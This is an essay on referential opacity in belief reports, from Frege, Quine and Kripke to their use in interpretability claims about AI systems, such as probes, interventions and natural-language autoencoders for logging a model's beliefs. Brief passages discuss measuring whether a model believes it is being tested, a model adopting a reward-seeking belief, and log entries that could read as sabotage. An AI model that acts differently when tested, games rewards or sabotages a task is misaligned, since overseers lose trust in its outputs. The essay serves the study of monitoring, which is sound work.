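# Referential opacity in attributing beliefs to AI systems

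## Belief reports and what interpretability measures

A position in a sentence is referentially opaque if replacing the term there with another term for the same thing can turn a true sentence into a false one. Otherwise, the position is transparent. Philosophers of language have studied opacity mainly in reports of what people believe, want or fear. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what neural networks are doing, now make claims of much the same form, for instance that a language model believes it is being tested, or that one of its internal states represents Texas. They support these claims with measurements of the numbers inside the network. How much the wording of a claim matters depends on what the measurements can distinguish.

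### Belief reports and the rule of substitution

A belief report is a sentence of the form "S believes that a is F", where S is the believer, "a" is a name or description, and "F" is a predicate. The clause after "that" expresses a proposition, which can be true or false, and the report relates the believer to it. Reports with "hopes that" and "fears that" work in the same way, and philosophers call belief, hope and fear propositional attitudes.

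Two terms co-refer when they refer to the same thing. In classical logic, if a is identical to b, one may infer from a sentence containing "a" the same sentence with "b" in its place. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* illustrates this rule of substitution with an example: Istanbul is Constantinople, and Istanbul straddles Europe and Asia, so Constantinople straddles Europe and Asia. The rule is hard to doubt, because whatever is true of an object is true of it under either name.

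If we treat the Superman stories as fact, Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly but does not know that he is her colleague Clark Kent. The rule yields "Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly", which most people would call false and Lois would reject. Her ignorance explains why she never draws the conclusion herself, but it does not block the inference. The rule requires the identity to be true and, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, has no premise about what Lois knows.

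The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* gives an argument for the intuition. It starts from the principle, which Saul Kripke named disquotation, that someone who sincerely and competently accepts a sentence believes what it expresses. Lois accepts "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is not strong", so she believes both. If we could validly substitute "Clark Kent" for "Superman" in reports of her beliefs, she would also believe that Clark Kent is strong, contradicting her belief that he is not. That would make her irrational, when she only lacks the information that Superman is Clark Kent. The argument relies on what Lois is willing to say, and such evidence is scarce when the supposed believer is a pattern of numbers.

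Some philosophers deny that the rule fails. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) includes a short proof that opaque positions cannot arise if the meaning of a sentence depends only on the meanings of its parts and every expression keeps the same meaning in every context. Gottlob Frege, who raised the puzzle in 1892, in effect gave up the second condition. On his account, a name inside a belief report refers to a way of thinking of the man, so "Superman" and "Clark Kent" do not co-refer there and the rule does not apply. Other philosophers keep the second condition and hold that "Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly" is true but misleading.

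The term "referentially opaque" comes from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who applied it to "believes that" in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956). Cicero and Tully were the same Roman, but if Tom believes that Cicero denounced Catiline, we cannot conclude that Tom believes Tully did. On this notional reading, the report conveys how the believer thinks of the thing. Quine contrasted it with a relational reading, on which the report conveys only which thing the belief is about, so one name can be substituted for the other.

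### Names, predicates and equivalent sentences

Quine's argument is about swapping terms that refer to the same thing. Swapping co-extensive predicates or logically equivalent sentences can also change whether a belief report is true, and it is easy to mistake either case for the Superman problem.

Predicates are co-extensive when they are true of exactly the same things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines a garage that holds the only three racing cars Bentley ever built, all from the 1920s. "Car in my garage" and "Bentley racing car" then apply to the same three objects, but a neighbour can believe that every car in the garage is old without having any beliefs about Bentleys. Quine noticed that a person can likewise hunt unicorns without hunting griffins, even though "unicorn" and "griffin" are co-extensive because neither is true of anything.

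Logically equivalent sentences are true in exactly the same circumstances, but someone can believe one without believing the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) illustrates the same point with seeing. If you see that Mary has an ice cream, it does not follow that you see that Mary has an ice cream and John either is or is not eating chips. The added clause about John is a logical truth, so the two sentences are equivalent, but you may not be looking at John.

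For experimenters, the practical difference lies in what would separate the two wordings. Parking a Bugatti in the garage would make the two predicates apply to different things. No such change could separate Superman from Clark Kent, because they are the same man, and on Kripke's widely held view the two names pick out that man in every possible circumstance. Only the way the believer handles the two names, or the cape and the spectacles, could reveal a difference. Descriptions, unlike names, can pick out different things in different circumstances. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both pick out Texas, but if the border had run elsewhere, the first would have picked out another state.

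Many disputes in interpretability are about which predicate to apply to an internal state. Researchers choose one that fits the range of inputs the state responds to, but other predicates fit the same range. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose dogs usually cause a certain activation, but a horse in poor light also causes it. Something has to make the activation a representation of dogs that is mistaken about the horse, rather than an accurate representation of a wider class that includes both.

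Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, raise a similar objection to a measure of whether a model believes that it is being tested. The measure is higher on test transcripts than on ordinary use, and it falls when researchers make the test prompts more realistic. A state that tracked only how artificial the prompts are, or how benchmarks are formatted, would rise and fall in the same way. The objection is a good one, but it does not involve substituting one name of a thing for another, and better-designed data could in principle answer it.

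### Looking inside a network

A neural network processes its input in successive layers, each of which computes a list of numbers called an activation. Researchers study these activations by looking for features, which are directions or units in the space of activations that they label with concepts. In a small experiment that Šekrst and Geld use as their benchmark, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) asked the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They looked for features to find out whether the model had reached this answer through an intermediate step involving Texas, and found that a feature they had labelled "Texas" became active before the answer appeared.

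The researchers then tested this hypothesis about the route from question to answer with an intervention, which means changing an activation or a weight and observing how the output changes. They suppressed the Texas feature and substituted one they associated with California, and the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld regard this as the best available standard of evidence, with the reservation that the features belonged to a second network, trained to imitate the original model and built to have parts that were easier to read. The changed answer, however, came from the original model.

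A probe takes less work to build. For this example, a researcher would run the model on many passages, some about Texas and some about other states, record the activations, and train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier also succeeds on new passages, the activations carry information about whether Texas is the topic. That alone does not show that the model uses the information.

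Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, matches probes and interventions with two families of philosophical theory. In information-based theories, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the right conditions, and probes measure correlation. In use-based theories, what a state represents depends on the further processing and behaviour it drives, and interventions test those effects. He adds that use-based theories handle abstract concepts better but often leave the content indeterminate.

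Researchers use the word "feature" both for parts of a model and for properties of what its input shows, such as fur or a curved edge. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four meanings, all of them internal to the model: single neurons, directions in activation space, entries in a dictionary that a second network has learned, and nodes in a circuit. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* separates the two uses with a distinction from the philosophy of mind. The vehicle is the internal item that represents something, and the content is what it represents.

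Opacity is a problem when we describe a representation's content, but not when we describe its vehicle. The Texas feature is the same direction in activation space whatever we call it, so any term for that direction will do. But if Lindsey and colleagues had labelled the feature's content "the Lone Star State", their intervention would have had the same result and supported that label equally well.

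### Chalmers's thought log

A labelled feature gives a researcher at most a concept. The philosopher of mind David Chalmers argues that concepts are not enough, because *kill* and *humans* could both be active in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans". A researcher also needs to know the system's attitude to a proposition, since believing that a war has broken out is very different from having a war as a goal. Chalmers calls the larger task propositional interpretability, which means working out from a system's mechanisms and behaviour which propositions it has attitudes to and what those attitudes are. Part of that task is to find out how vehicles that represent objects and properties combine into vehicles that represent facts, a question that *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) also raises.

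Chalmers tries to keep the programme independent of whether networks have minds. He speaks of generalised attitudes, in a sense so broad that even a thermostat has them, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that ascribing beliefs to highly capable models predicts their outputs well, but likewise leaves open whether the models really believe anything.

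Chalmers's concrete challenge is thought logging. A thought-logging system would take in the computational facts about an AI system, along with relevant facts about its surroundings, and produce a running list of its attitudes. The full list might be infinite, since a system that believes *p* arguably also believes *p or q* for every *q*. He therefore suggests recording only the attitudes active at a given moment, which a network would hold in its activations, or only the most significant ones. In his sample log, from a game of chess, the system has the goal of winning, judges with a credence of 0.8 that it will win if it moves its queen to f8, and so acquires the goal of moving its queen to f8.

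Chalmers takes the format of a log entry from David Lewis, who asked in 1974 how one might work out a person's beliefs and desires from the physical facts about them. Lewis's template names the subject, the attitude, its degree and the time, and then "the proposition expressed, in context c, by the sentence", followed by a blank that someone has to fill with a sentence. Every entry in the log is therefore an attitude report, and most will contain names or descriptions that have co-referring alternatives.

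Suppose the chess system has misjudged the position and moving the queen to f8 loses. "The move to f8" and "the move that loses me the game" then refer to the same move. Substituting the second description for the first turns the harmless entry "Goal: I make the move to f8" into "Goal: I make the move that loses me the game", which anyone supervising the system would take as evidence of sabotage. A designer could stipulate that entries convey only which move the system is aiming at. Both entries would then be correct, but the log would no longer distinguish a system that blunders from one that throws the game. Leaving the activations untranslated would avoid the choice of words, but people could not read the resulting log.

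Writing the log in English does not imply that the system thinks in English. Quine was willing to describe a mouse's fear of a cat with an English sentence, and compared this to calling a prehistoric ocean current clockwise. Chalmers also allows some freedom in the choice of terms, since a log could usually use "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water" without losing much explanatory power. Whether anything is lost depends on how the system itself picks out the liquid, which a researcher would have to measure.

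Chalmers wrote in January 2025 that no broad and reliable techniques for this existed. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method whose output looks much like a log. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation into a passage of English, and the other turns the passage back into an activation. They are trained to make this reconstruction as close as possible to the original. The reconstructions capture 60 to 80 per cent of the variation among activations.

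When the researchers paraphrased the passages or translated them into French, the score dropped only slightly. This suggests that the two copies do not rely on a hidden code, but it also means that the score does little to determine the wording. A paraphrase keeps the meaning, whereas "the Lone Star State" and "the state where Dallas is" share only what they refer to. Šekrst and Geld use this pair to imagine a reconstructor that recovers only Texas. The two phrases would then get the same score, although only the second hints at how the model got from Dallas to Austin. They concede that a real activation carries much more than Texas, so in practice the scores would differ somewhat. That difference would still measure closeness to the activation, not whether the description is true.

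A closely related method provides similar evidence. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev's descriptions could be used to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many false details in their passages and advise reading them for recurring themes. That is sensible, but a reader who attends only to themes will miss small differences between descriptions of the same thing.

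Identifying the attitude is no easier than choosing the wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while its instructions indicated a reward for even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. When they edited the English passage so that even numbers brought a penalty, and converted the edit into a change in the activation, the model gave odd numbers much more often. They read this as evidence of a latent belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the result would have been the same if the edit had changed a representation of the instructions, or a mere disposition towards certain outputs.

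*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes another approach, in which a model learns to answer English questions about a second model's activations. Here the researcher chooses the words earlier, when writing the question, for example by asking about "the Lone Star State" rather than "Texas".

Suppose "a" and "b" refer to the same thing, and a probe or an intervention supports the statement that a network represents a as being F. If the statement that it represents b as being F could still be false, the position occupied by "a" is opaque, and anyone who makes the first statement needs a measurement that favours "a" over "b". If the second statement must be true whenever the first is, the position is transparent, and the first statement gives no grounds for predicting what the network will do when the same thing is described as "b". Predicates need a separate test. If F and G are true of the same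 items in the data, the researcher needs a further input on which they differ before reporting that the network represents a as F and not as G.

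## Ralph and the spy: Quine's argument and its critics

Quine wrote his 1956 article to solve a problem about the relational reading of belief reports. He thought that reading was indispensable, because we often need to say that someone has a belief about a particular person. But he also thought that opacity made the obvious way of writing it in logical notation nonsense.

### Two ways to believe that someone is a spy

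"I want a sloop" can mean that I want a particular boat. More often it means that any sloop would do, and that I want what Quine calls "relief from slooplessness". Spanish speakers mark this difference with the mood of the verb. "Procuro un perro que habla", with the indicative, is about a certain talking dog, whereas "Procuro un perro que hable", with the subjunctive, means that I am trying to find any dog that talks.

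"Ralph believes that someone is a spy" is ambiguous in the same way. Logicians write "∃x" for "there is something, call it x, such that", and call this symbol a quantifier. The two readings are then:

- Notional: Ralph believes that ∃x (x is a spy).
- Relational: ∃x (Ralph believes that x is a spy).

On the notional reading, Ralph believes that there are spies, as nearly everyone does. On the relational reading, there is a particular person whom Ralph believes to be a spy. The formulas for the two readings differ only in where the quantifier is placed. In the relational formula, it is outside the belief clause and binds a variable inside it, which philosophers call quantifying in.

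### The man in the brown hat

Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously, and he believes that this man is a spy. He also knows vaguely of a grey-haired pillar of the community, whom he remembers seeing only once, at the beach, and whom he does not suspect. Ralph does not realise that they are one man, Bernard J. Ortcutt. Quine's argument about him can be set out in eight steps:

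1. Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy.
2. Ralph does not believe that the man seen at the beach is a spy.
3. The man in the brown hat is the man seen at the beach.
4. So, substituting one description for the other in step 1, Ralph believes that the man seen at the beach is a spy.
5. Step 4 contradicts step 2, although steps 1 to 3 are all true in the story. Substitution therefore fails here, and the position after "believes that" is opaque.
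6. The formula "∃x (Ralph believes that x is a spy)" makes sense only if a person either meets the condition "Ralph believes that x is a spy" or does not, however we describe that person.
7. Ortcutt seems to meet the condition if we describe him as the man in the brown hat, and to fail it if we describe him as the man seen at the beach.
8. So the formula makes no sense.

The rule of substitution justifies only step 4. The last three steps depend on the further idea that a variable works like a bare pronoun. If we point at Ortcutt and ask whether Ralph believes that *he* is a spy, the word "he" refers to Ortcutt without mentioning the hat or the beach, so it gives us no basis for choosing between the two answers.

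Quine later called whole constructions transparent or opaque, and on this usage the opaque construction is "Ralph believes that". As a University of Washington course handout explains, any other term for Ortcutt can replace the description in "The man in the brown hat is a spy" without changing the sentence's truth value, but this is no longer guaranteed when "Ralph believes that" is added in front.

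One could answer that Ralph does believe Ortcutt to be a spy. But Ralph sincerely says "Bernard J. Ortcutt is no spy", so Quine objected that we would then have to accept that Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy while sincerely denying the sentence "Ortcutt is a spy". Quine wanted to rule out such combinations, though some of his critics accept them.

Quine's own solution was to treat relational belief as a relation among three things, here Ralph, Ortcutt, and the attribute of being a spy, while notional belief relates only a believer and a proposition. He wrote the relational belief as "Ralph believes z(z is a spy) of Ortcutt", where "z(z is a spy)" names the attribute. Only the name of the attribute is opaque. "Ortcutt" is outside it, so any other term for the man, or a variable, can replace it. The formula "∃x [Ralph believes z(z is a spy) of x]" therefore makes sense, and it is true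 in the story.

Quine was also unhappy with attributes and propositions, which he called "creatures of darkness" because he knew of no clear principle for deciding when two of them are the same. He suggested saying instead that Ralph "believes-true" a sentence, but then we must also specify the sentence's language, since the same string of words could mean something else in another. The logician Alonzo Church had already objected to analyses of this sort. If we translate "He believes the proposition meant by 'There are unicorns' in English" into German, a German who knows no English will not learn that the belief is about unicorns.

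### Is quantifying in really nonsense?

Salmon (1995), in *Relational Belief*, argues that the second half of Quine's argument is a fallacy, and repeats an analogy with time that several critics had used. He was writing in 1990, when George Bush senior was president. "In 1978, George Bush was a Republican" is true. "In 1978, the United States President was a Republican" is false if it is about whoever held the office then, since that was Jimmy Carter. Yet in 1990 the name and the description referred to the same man. Nobody concludes that "In 1978, x was a Republican" makes no sense when x is Bush, because he was a Republican in 1978 however we describe him.

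The analogy shows that a failure of substitution between descriptions does not make quantifying in senseless. But we can check Bush's party membership in 1978 without any description of him, and it is less clear what it would mean for Ortcutt himself to meet the condition on Ralph's beliefs. Salmon takes an answer from Bertrand Russell's 1905 work. When x stands for Ortcutt, the clause "that x is a spy" expresses what philosophers call a singular proposition, which has the man himself as a constituent in place of any description of him. This proposition differs from the propositions that the man in the brown hat is a spy and that the man seen at the beach is a spy, and Ralph could believe it whether or not he believes either of those.

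Salmon argues that even if one doubts that people ever believe singular propositions, the idea that they do is at least coherent, and that this is enough to refute the charge of nonsense. On his view, step 6 may be right, but step 7 does not follow from the failure of substitution. His argument seems correct, but it does not challenge the first five steps or settle what Ralph's mind must be like for him to believe something of Ortcutt.

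### When a belief is about someone in particular

Exportation is the inference from a notional report to a relational one, for instance from "Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy" to "Ralph believes of the man in the brown hat that he is a spy". The description is now outside the opaque clause, so we can replace it with "Ortcutt". In 1956 Quine thought this inference was valid in general.

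Ralph also believes that the man seen at the beach is not a spy. It follows by exportation that Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy and also believes of Ortcutt that he is not. Quine accepted both conclusions but denied that we may combine them into a single belief that Ortcutt is both a spy and not a spy, which would make Ralph irrational.

*Quantifying In* (Kaplan 1968) presents a case in which exportation goes badly wrong. Ralph believes that there are spies and that no two of them are the same height. He concludes that one of them is the shortest, and so believes that the shortest spy is a spy. If there is in fact a shortest spy, exportation implies that there is someone, namely that spy, whom Ralph believes to be a spy, although he suspects nobody. Unrestricted exportation therefore almost eliminates the difference between the two readings, which Quine had called "vast".

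Kaplan did not take relational belief as basic, as Quine had. He tried to define it in terms of notional belief, beginning with a formula in which α ranges over names and descriptions:

∃α (α denotes Ortcutt, and Ralph believes the sentence "α is a spy")

This means that Ralph has some name or description for Ortcutt under which he believes him to be a spy. This analysis makes exportation valid, so if Ralph believes that the shortest spy is a spy, it follows that he believes the person who is in fact the shortest spy to be a spy. Kaplan concluded that a name must do more than denote someone for Ralph to have a belief about that person under it, and he set three conditions.

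Kaplan's first condition is that the name denote the person, which he takes to depend on the name's descriptive content. The second is that it be a name *of* that person for the believer, in a causal sense he explained with photographs. A picture of one twin may look just like the other, but it is a picture of the twin who stood in front of the camera. Likewise, a name is of someone for Ralph only if that person played the right part in how Ralph came to use it. Kaplan would not let anyone acquire beliefs about an unborn child by naming the first baby of the twenty-second century "Newman 1". The third condition is that the name be vivid. It must belong to a body of images, names and partial descriptions rich enough to give the person a major role in what Kaplan called the believer's "inner story". Vividness is a matter of degree and depends only on the believer's state of mind, so an imaginary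 person can have a vivid name.

"The shortest spy" fails the causal condition because Ralph arrived at it by general reasoning in which the spy played no part. Kaplan justified the vividness condition with Sherlock Holmes. When Holmes first examines a victim, "the murderer" denotes the killer and has the right causal link to him, since Holmes is looking at what the killer did. But we would not yet say that there is a person whom Holmes believes to be the murderer, because that would lead us to expect an arrest.

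Salmon thinks that arguments of this kind confuse having a belief about someone with having an opinion about who that person is. Holmes may have no opinion about who the murderer is and still form beliefs about him from the clues, such as that he is an elderly bachelor who is fond of pasta and owns a sheepdog. Salmon makes the objection against a later statement of Kaplan's, but it applies equally to the vividness condition. Whether someone has an opinion about who a person is depends on what we want to know, whereas a belief about a person requires only some real connection to them, perhaps a slight one. So in Kaplan's account, the causal condition mostly determines whom a belief is about, while the vividness condition concerns whether the believer has an opinion about who that person is.

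Quine eventually restricted exportation too. According to Salmon, Quine came to require a second premise, either that Ralph knows who the person is or that there is someone whom Ralph believes to be that person. The latter option is itself a report of relational belief, so it cannot explain what relational belief is. Kaplan later gave up his 1968 analysis.

Other philosophers defend unrestricted exportation and accept that Ralph has a belief about the shortest spy. Saul Kripke argued that unrestricted exportation has consequences even its supporters would find implausible. *Against Kripke on Unrestricted Exportation* (2020) replies that those consequences do not follow. Restricting exportation could also rule out Ralph's belief about Ortcutt. Kaplan noted that one might question whether a few glimpses of a man in a hat were vivid enough, and that the logician Jaakko Hintikka had seemed unwilling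 to allow Ralph a belief about Ortcutt on that basis.

### What a name contributes to a belief report

The first five steps of Quine's argument show that substitution fails for descriptions but don't explain why. Frege's explanation, that terms inside a belief report refer to ways of thinking of things, can look ad hoc. Kaplan defended it by comparing belief reports with the remark that F.D.R. ran for office many times but *F.D.R.* ran on television only once. The second "F.D.R." names a television programme, so the rule of substitution doesn't allow us to replace it with another name for the president. Frege likewise thought that the rule has no exceptions, and that we misapply it when we overlook a change of reference.

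"The man in the brown hat" in step 1 refers to one way of thinking of Ortcutt, which Frege called a sense, and "the man seen at the beach" in step 2 refers to another. Step 3 is about the man and does not equate the two senses, so step 4 does not follow.

Pronouns are a problem for this account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example like this: "Jill climbed the hill with Jack, and he believes that she went up first". The word "she" is inside the belief clause, yet it seems to refer to Jill herself, as "Jill" does outside it. A follower of Frege can borrow Kaplan's method and read the sentence as meaning that Jack has some way of thinking of Jill under which he believes that she went up first. The word "I" raises a harder problem. If Bob Smith says "Alice believes that I will solve an important problem in physics", we learn nothing from "I" about how Alice thinks of him,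 and she certainly need not think of him as "I".

Some philosophers keep Frege's senses but give up the change of reference. They cite Quine's example of the painter Giorgione, whose name means roughly "big George" and who was also called Barbarelli. "Giorgione is so-called because of his size" is true, but "Barbarelli is so-called because of his size" is false. Both names refer to the painter in the ordinary way, but substitution fails because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, changing the name also changes what "so" refers to. "Believes" might be sensitive to the sense of a nearby name in a similar way.

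Nathan Salmon and Scott Soames reject the view that names have senses of this kind. They develop John Stuart Mill's idea that a name contributes only the thing it names to what a sentence says. "Ortcutt is a spy" then expresses a singular proposition about Ortcutt, and the sentence would express the same proposition with any other name for him. Swapping two names for the same thing in a belief report therefore never changes the report's truth value. Swapping descriptions still can, because a description contributes its descriptive content.

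Quine counted "Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy" as false. Salmon counts it as true, however strongly Ralph denies that Ortcutt is a spy. Salmon explains that denial by saying that a person can fail to recognise the same proposition in a different guise, just as Ralph failed to recognise the same man in a different place. Ralph believes the proposition when he thinks of Ortcutt as the man in the hat, but rejects it when he hears the name "Ortcutt".

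The report would still be misleading. If a neighbour told the police that Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy, they would expect Ralph to say so himself and to be alarmed if he saw Ortcutt's name on a list of guests at a missile base, but he would do neither. On this view, people mistake the misleading report for a false one because we usually report beliefs using names that the believer would also use.

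The obvious objection is that what a belief report suggests is the part we care about. We use belief reports to explain and predict what people do, and Ralph's behaviour depends on whether he thinks of Ortcutt as the man in the hat. Salmon can reply that the guise explains this behaviour and that the truth of the report doesn't have to. That reply is consistent, but it means that most of the explanation comes from information the report does not express.

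On Salmon's account, even an observer who knows all the relevant facts can be wrong about what Ralph believes. Salmon imagines Kevin, who knows that the man in the hat is Ortcutt. Kevin says that Ralph does not believe that Ortcutt is a spy, but does believe *of* Ortcutt that he is one. Many philosophers would agree with Kevin. Salmon thinks that Kevin has mistaken one proposition for two, just as Ralph has mistaken one man for two.

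### Propositions as sets of possible worlds

Robert Stalnaker, most fully in *Inquiry* (1984), starts from the idea that to believe something is to rule out some of the ways things might have been, which philosophers call possible worlds. He therefore identifies a proposition with the set of worlds in which it is true.

This handles the original story well. There are possible worlds in which one man wears the brown hat and another goes to the beach, so the two descriptions yield different sets. In every world that fits Ralph's beliefs, the first man is a spy and the second is not. Ralph is wrong about which world he lives in, but his beliefs are consistent.

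Names are harder, because if a name picks out the same man in every world, as Kripke holds, swapping two names for Ortcutt doesn't change the set of worlds that makes up the proposition. Stalnaker answers that we often use a sentence to convey something about its own words. When Ralph denies "Ortcutt is a spy", he rules out worlds in which the man *called* "Ortcutt" is a spy, and a report of his belief can be about those worlds.

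A more serious problem comes from necessary truths, which are true in every possible world. There is only one set of all worlds, and so only one necessary proposition. Anyone who believes that two and two make four thereby believes Fermat's last theorem and every other truth of mathematics. Stalnaker accepts this and gives two explanations of why mathematics is still hard. A student may be missing a fact about a formula, namely that it expresses the necessary proposition. People may also keep their beliefs in separate compartments, so that they never draw the consequences of all of them together.

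The first explanation works for someone who cannot read the formula. It works less well for a student who knows what every symbol means and still cannot tell whether the formula is true. The meanings of the symbols and the mathematical facts together determine that it is true, and she knows the meanings, so the information she lacks seems to be mathematical after all. The second explanation is more promising, but it makes the content of a belief depend on how the believer stores and combines information, which a set of worlds does not represent.

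Soames argued in 1987 that treating propositions as sets of worlds is incompatible with his own view of names. Ancient astronomers believed that "Hesperus" referred to Hesperus and "Phosphorus" referred to Phosphorus. Both names refer to Venus, so if one can be substituted for the other in a belief report, the astronomers also believed that "Hesperus" referred to Hesperus and "Phosphorus" referred to Hesperus. In every world where that is true, the two names refer to the same thing. Adding "and the two names refer to the same thing" would therefore leave the set of worlds unchanged, and the astronomers would have believed the addition as well, which they did not. Soames kept substitution and concluded that propositions have parts, which sets of worlds do not. Someone who prefers Stalnaker's view of propositions as sets of worlds can reject substitution instead.

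### Pierre and Paderewski

In *A Puzzle About Belief*, Kripke (1979) questioned the assumption behind most of these disputes that cases like Superman's tell us something about substitution. He produced the same contradiction without substituting anything.

Pierre grows up in France and speaks only French. He has heard good things about London, and says "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to a shabby part of London and learns English from his neighbours, without translating between the two languages. He comes to say "London is not pretty" but still says "Londres est jolie", because he does not realise that he is living in the city he calls "Londres".

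Kripke's reasoning relies on two principles. Disquotation lets us infer what a competent speaker believes from what he sincerely accepts, and the translation principle holds that a correct translation of a true sentence is also true. Pierre's French sentence then gives us "Pierre believes that London is pretty", and his English sentence gives us "Pierre believes that London is not pretty". Even if Pierre is a leading logician, he can't discover his mistake by logic alone, because he lacks a piece of information.

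None of the possible answers is attractive. If we say that Pierre no longer believes that London is pretty, we imply that he has changed his mind, although he insists in French that he has not. If we deny that he believes that London is not pretty, we treat him differently from neighbours who use the same words and know the same local facts. Kripke adds that an electric shock that erased Pierre's memories of his French past would leave him exactly like those neighbours, and a shock that only destroys memories can hardly give someone a new belief. Denying that he has either belief combines these two problems, and saying that he has both means that he holds contradictory beliefs and has no way of noticing.

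We can even end up contradicting ourselves about what Pierre believes. Kripke considers a stronger form of disquotation, on which a speaker who is not holding anything back believes something if and only if he is disposed to accept a sentence that expresses it. Suppose Pierre has no opinion about the English sentence "London is pretty". We must then say both that he does not believe that London is pretty, because of his English, and that he does, because of his French.

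A follower of Frege would say that Pierre connects "Londres" and "London" with different descriptions. Kripke replies that Pierre might connect both names with the same description, the capital of England and the site of Buckingham Palace. He could do so as long as he supposed that "Angleterre" and "England" name two countries, and that "le Palais de Buckingham", which he pronounces in the French way, is a different palace. Kripke points out that many people could say no more about either Richard Feynman or Murray Gell-Mann than that he is a leading physicist. They can still wonder whether the two names refer to one man or two, so a difference in associated descriptions cannot be what allows them to wonder.

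Kripke also has a version of the puzzle within English, so blaming the translation does not help either. Peter hears of Paderewski as a famous pianist and accepts "Paderewski had musical talent". Elsewhere he hears of a Polish prime minister called Paderewski. He doubts that politicians are musical, assumes that these are two different men, and accepts "Paderewski had no musical talent". The pianist and the prime minister were the same man. Both sentences are in English and use the same name, so disquotation alone yields the contradictory beliefs.

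Kripke compares the usual argument against substitution to a mathematician's derivation of a contradiction from a new hypothesis and a principle that everyone takes for granted. If the principle produces contradictions by itself, the derivation does not refute the hypothesis. Ordinary translation practice can even seem to prove that substitution is valid. Hebrew has two names for Germany, "Ashkenaz" and "Germaniah", and English translators render both as "Germany". Translating a sentence into English and back can therefore replace one name with the other, and if translation preserves truth, so does the replacement.

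Kripke thought it would be foolish to draw any conclusion about whether names can be substituted for one another in belief reports while the principles we use to ascribe beliefs themselves lead to contradictions. *Pierre and circumspection in belief-formation* mentions a popular reply, that people sometimes do hold contradictory beliefs. Salmon (1989) defends his theory against Kripke in a similar way in *Illogical Belief*. If Pierre can fail to recognise a proposition when he meets it in a second guise, he can believe it and its negation without reasoning badly. This answers the charge of irrationality, but it does not explain the version of the puzzle in which we contradict ourselves, unless we also give up the stronger form of disquotation, as Salmon must.

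The first five steps of Quine's argument survive because they use descriptions. Kripke himself accepts that, when astronomers counted nine planets, someone could believe that the number of planets was even without believing that the square of three was even. But the extension to names, as in Quine's example of Cicero and Tully, loses its support.

Quine's reason for not saying that Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy is weaker too. He wanted to avoid describing anyone as sincerely denying a sentence while believing what it expresses. But Peter already fits that description when he denies "Paderewski had musical talent" with the politician in mind, and his case involves no quantifying in or substitution of names. Quine's question about Ortcutt remains, however. As Salmon points out, Kripke's puzzle is about what is in Pierre's head, whereas Quine's is about whether Ortcutt himself, apart from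 any description, is someone Ralph believes to be a spy.

### What follows for "x believes that a is F"

Quine, Frege, Kripke, Salmon and Stalnaker agree that when "a" is a description and the report is notional, replacing "a" with a co-referring description may turn a true report into a false one. Anyone who makes such a report therefore needs evidence about how x picks the thing out, not only about which thing it is.

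When "a" is a name, what we can infer from the report depends on which theory we choose. For Frege, the report is true only if x thinks of the thing in a way that matches the sense of the name, so we need evidence for using that particular name. For Salmon and Soames, the report is equally true with any other name for the same thing. This makes it easier to establish, but we can't infer from it how x will respond when the thing is called by another name. Stalnaker would ask which possibilities x rules out, and could not distinguish two necessarily equivalent beliefs by their content alone. If x handles two names for the same thing separately, as Pierre does, Kripke's puzzle suggests stating which sentences x accepts and how x came to use the names. Kripke warns that even a complete description of this kind may not settle what x believes.

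The truth of a relational report doesn't depend on which term we use for a, but it does require a link between x and a itself. Defenders of unrestricted exportation require only that x have a notional belief involving some term that denotes a. Kaplan (1968) also required a causal history and a vivid conception, and Quine later required x to know who or what a is.

Denials of relational belief can be ambiguous. Kaplan continues the story to a time when Ralph has begun to wonder whether the man at the beach is a spy, and neither believes nor disbelieves it. "Ralph does not believe Ortcutt to be a spy" could now mean that there is *some* way in which Ralph thinks of Ortcutt without believing him to be a spy, which is true. It could also mean that there is *no* way of thinking of Ortcutt under which Ralph believes him to be a spy, which is false because Ralph believes that the man in the brown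 hat is a spy. Quine's notation for relational belief does not include ways of thinking, so it cannot express the difference. Establishing the stronger denial would require checking every way in which Ralph thinks of Ortcutt, so a single sincere "no" from Ralph about the man at the beach would not be enough.

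## Malcolm's dog and the frog's fly: beliefs without a language

Most of the evidence about Ralph's beliefs comes from what he would say. Dogs and frogs can't talk, yet people explain what a dog does by what it believes, and biologists describe cells in a frog's eye as bug detectors. Quine's argument requires two descriptions of one thing and a believer who accepts only one of them. It is unclear what it would mean for an animal without language to accept a description.

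### The oldest tree in sight

The philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog chasing a neighbour's cat. The cat runs towards an oak, but swerves at the last moment and climbs a nearby maple. The dog misses the swerve, puts its paws on the trunk of the oak and barks up into the branches. Malcolm thought anyone watching could rightly say that the dog thinks the cat went up that oak.

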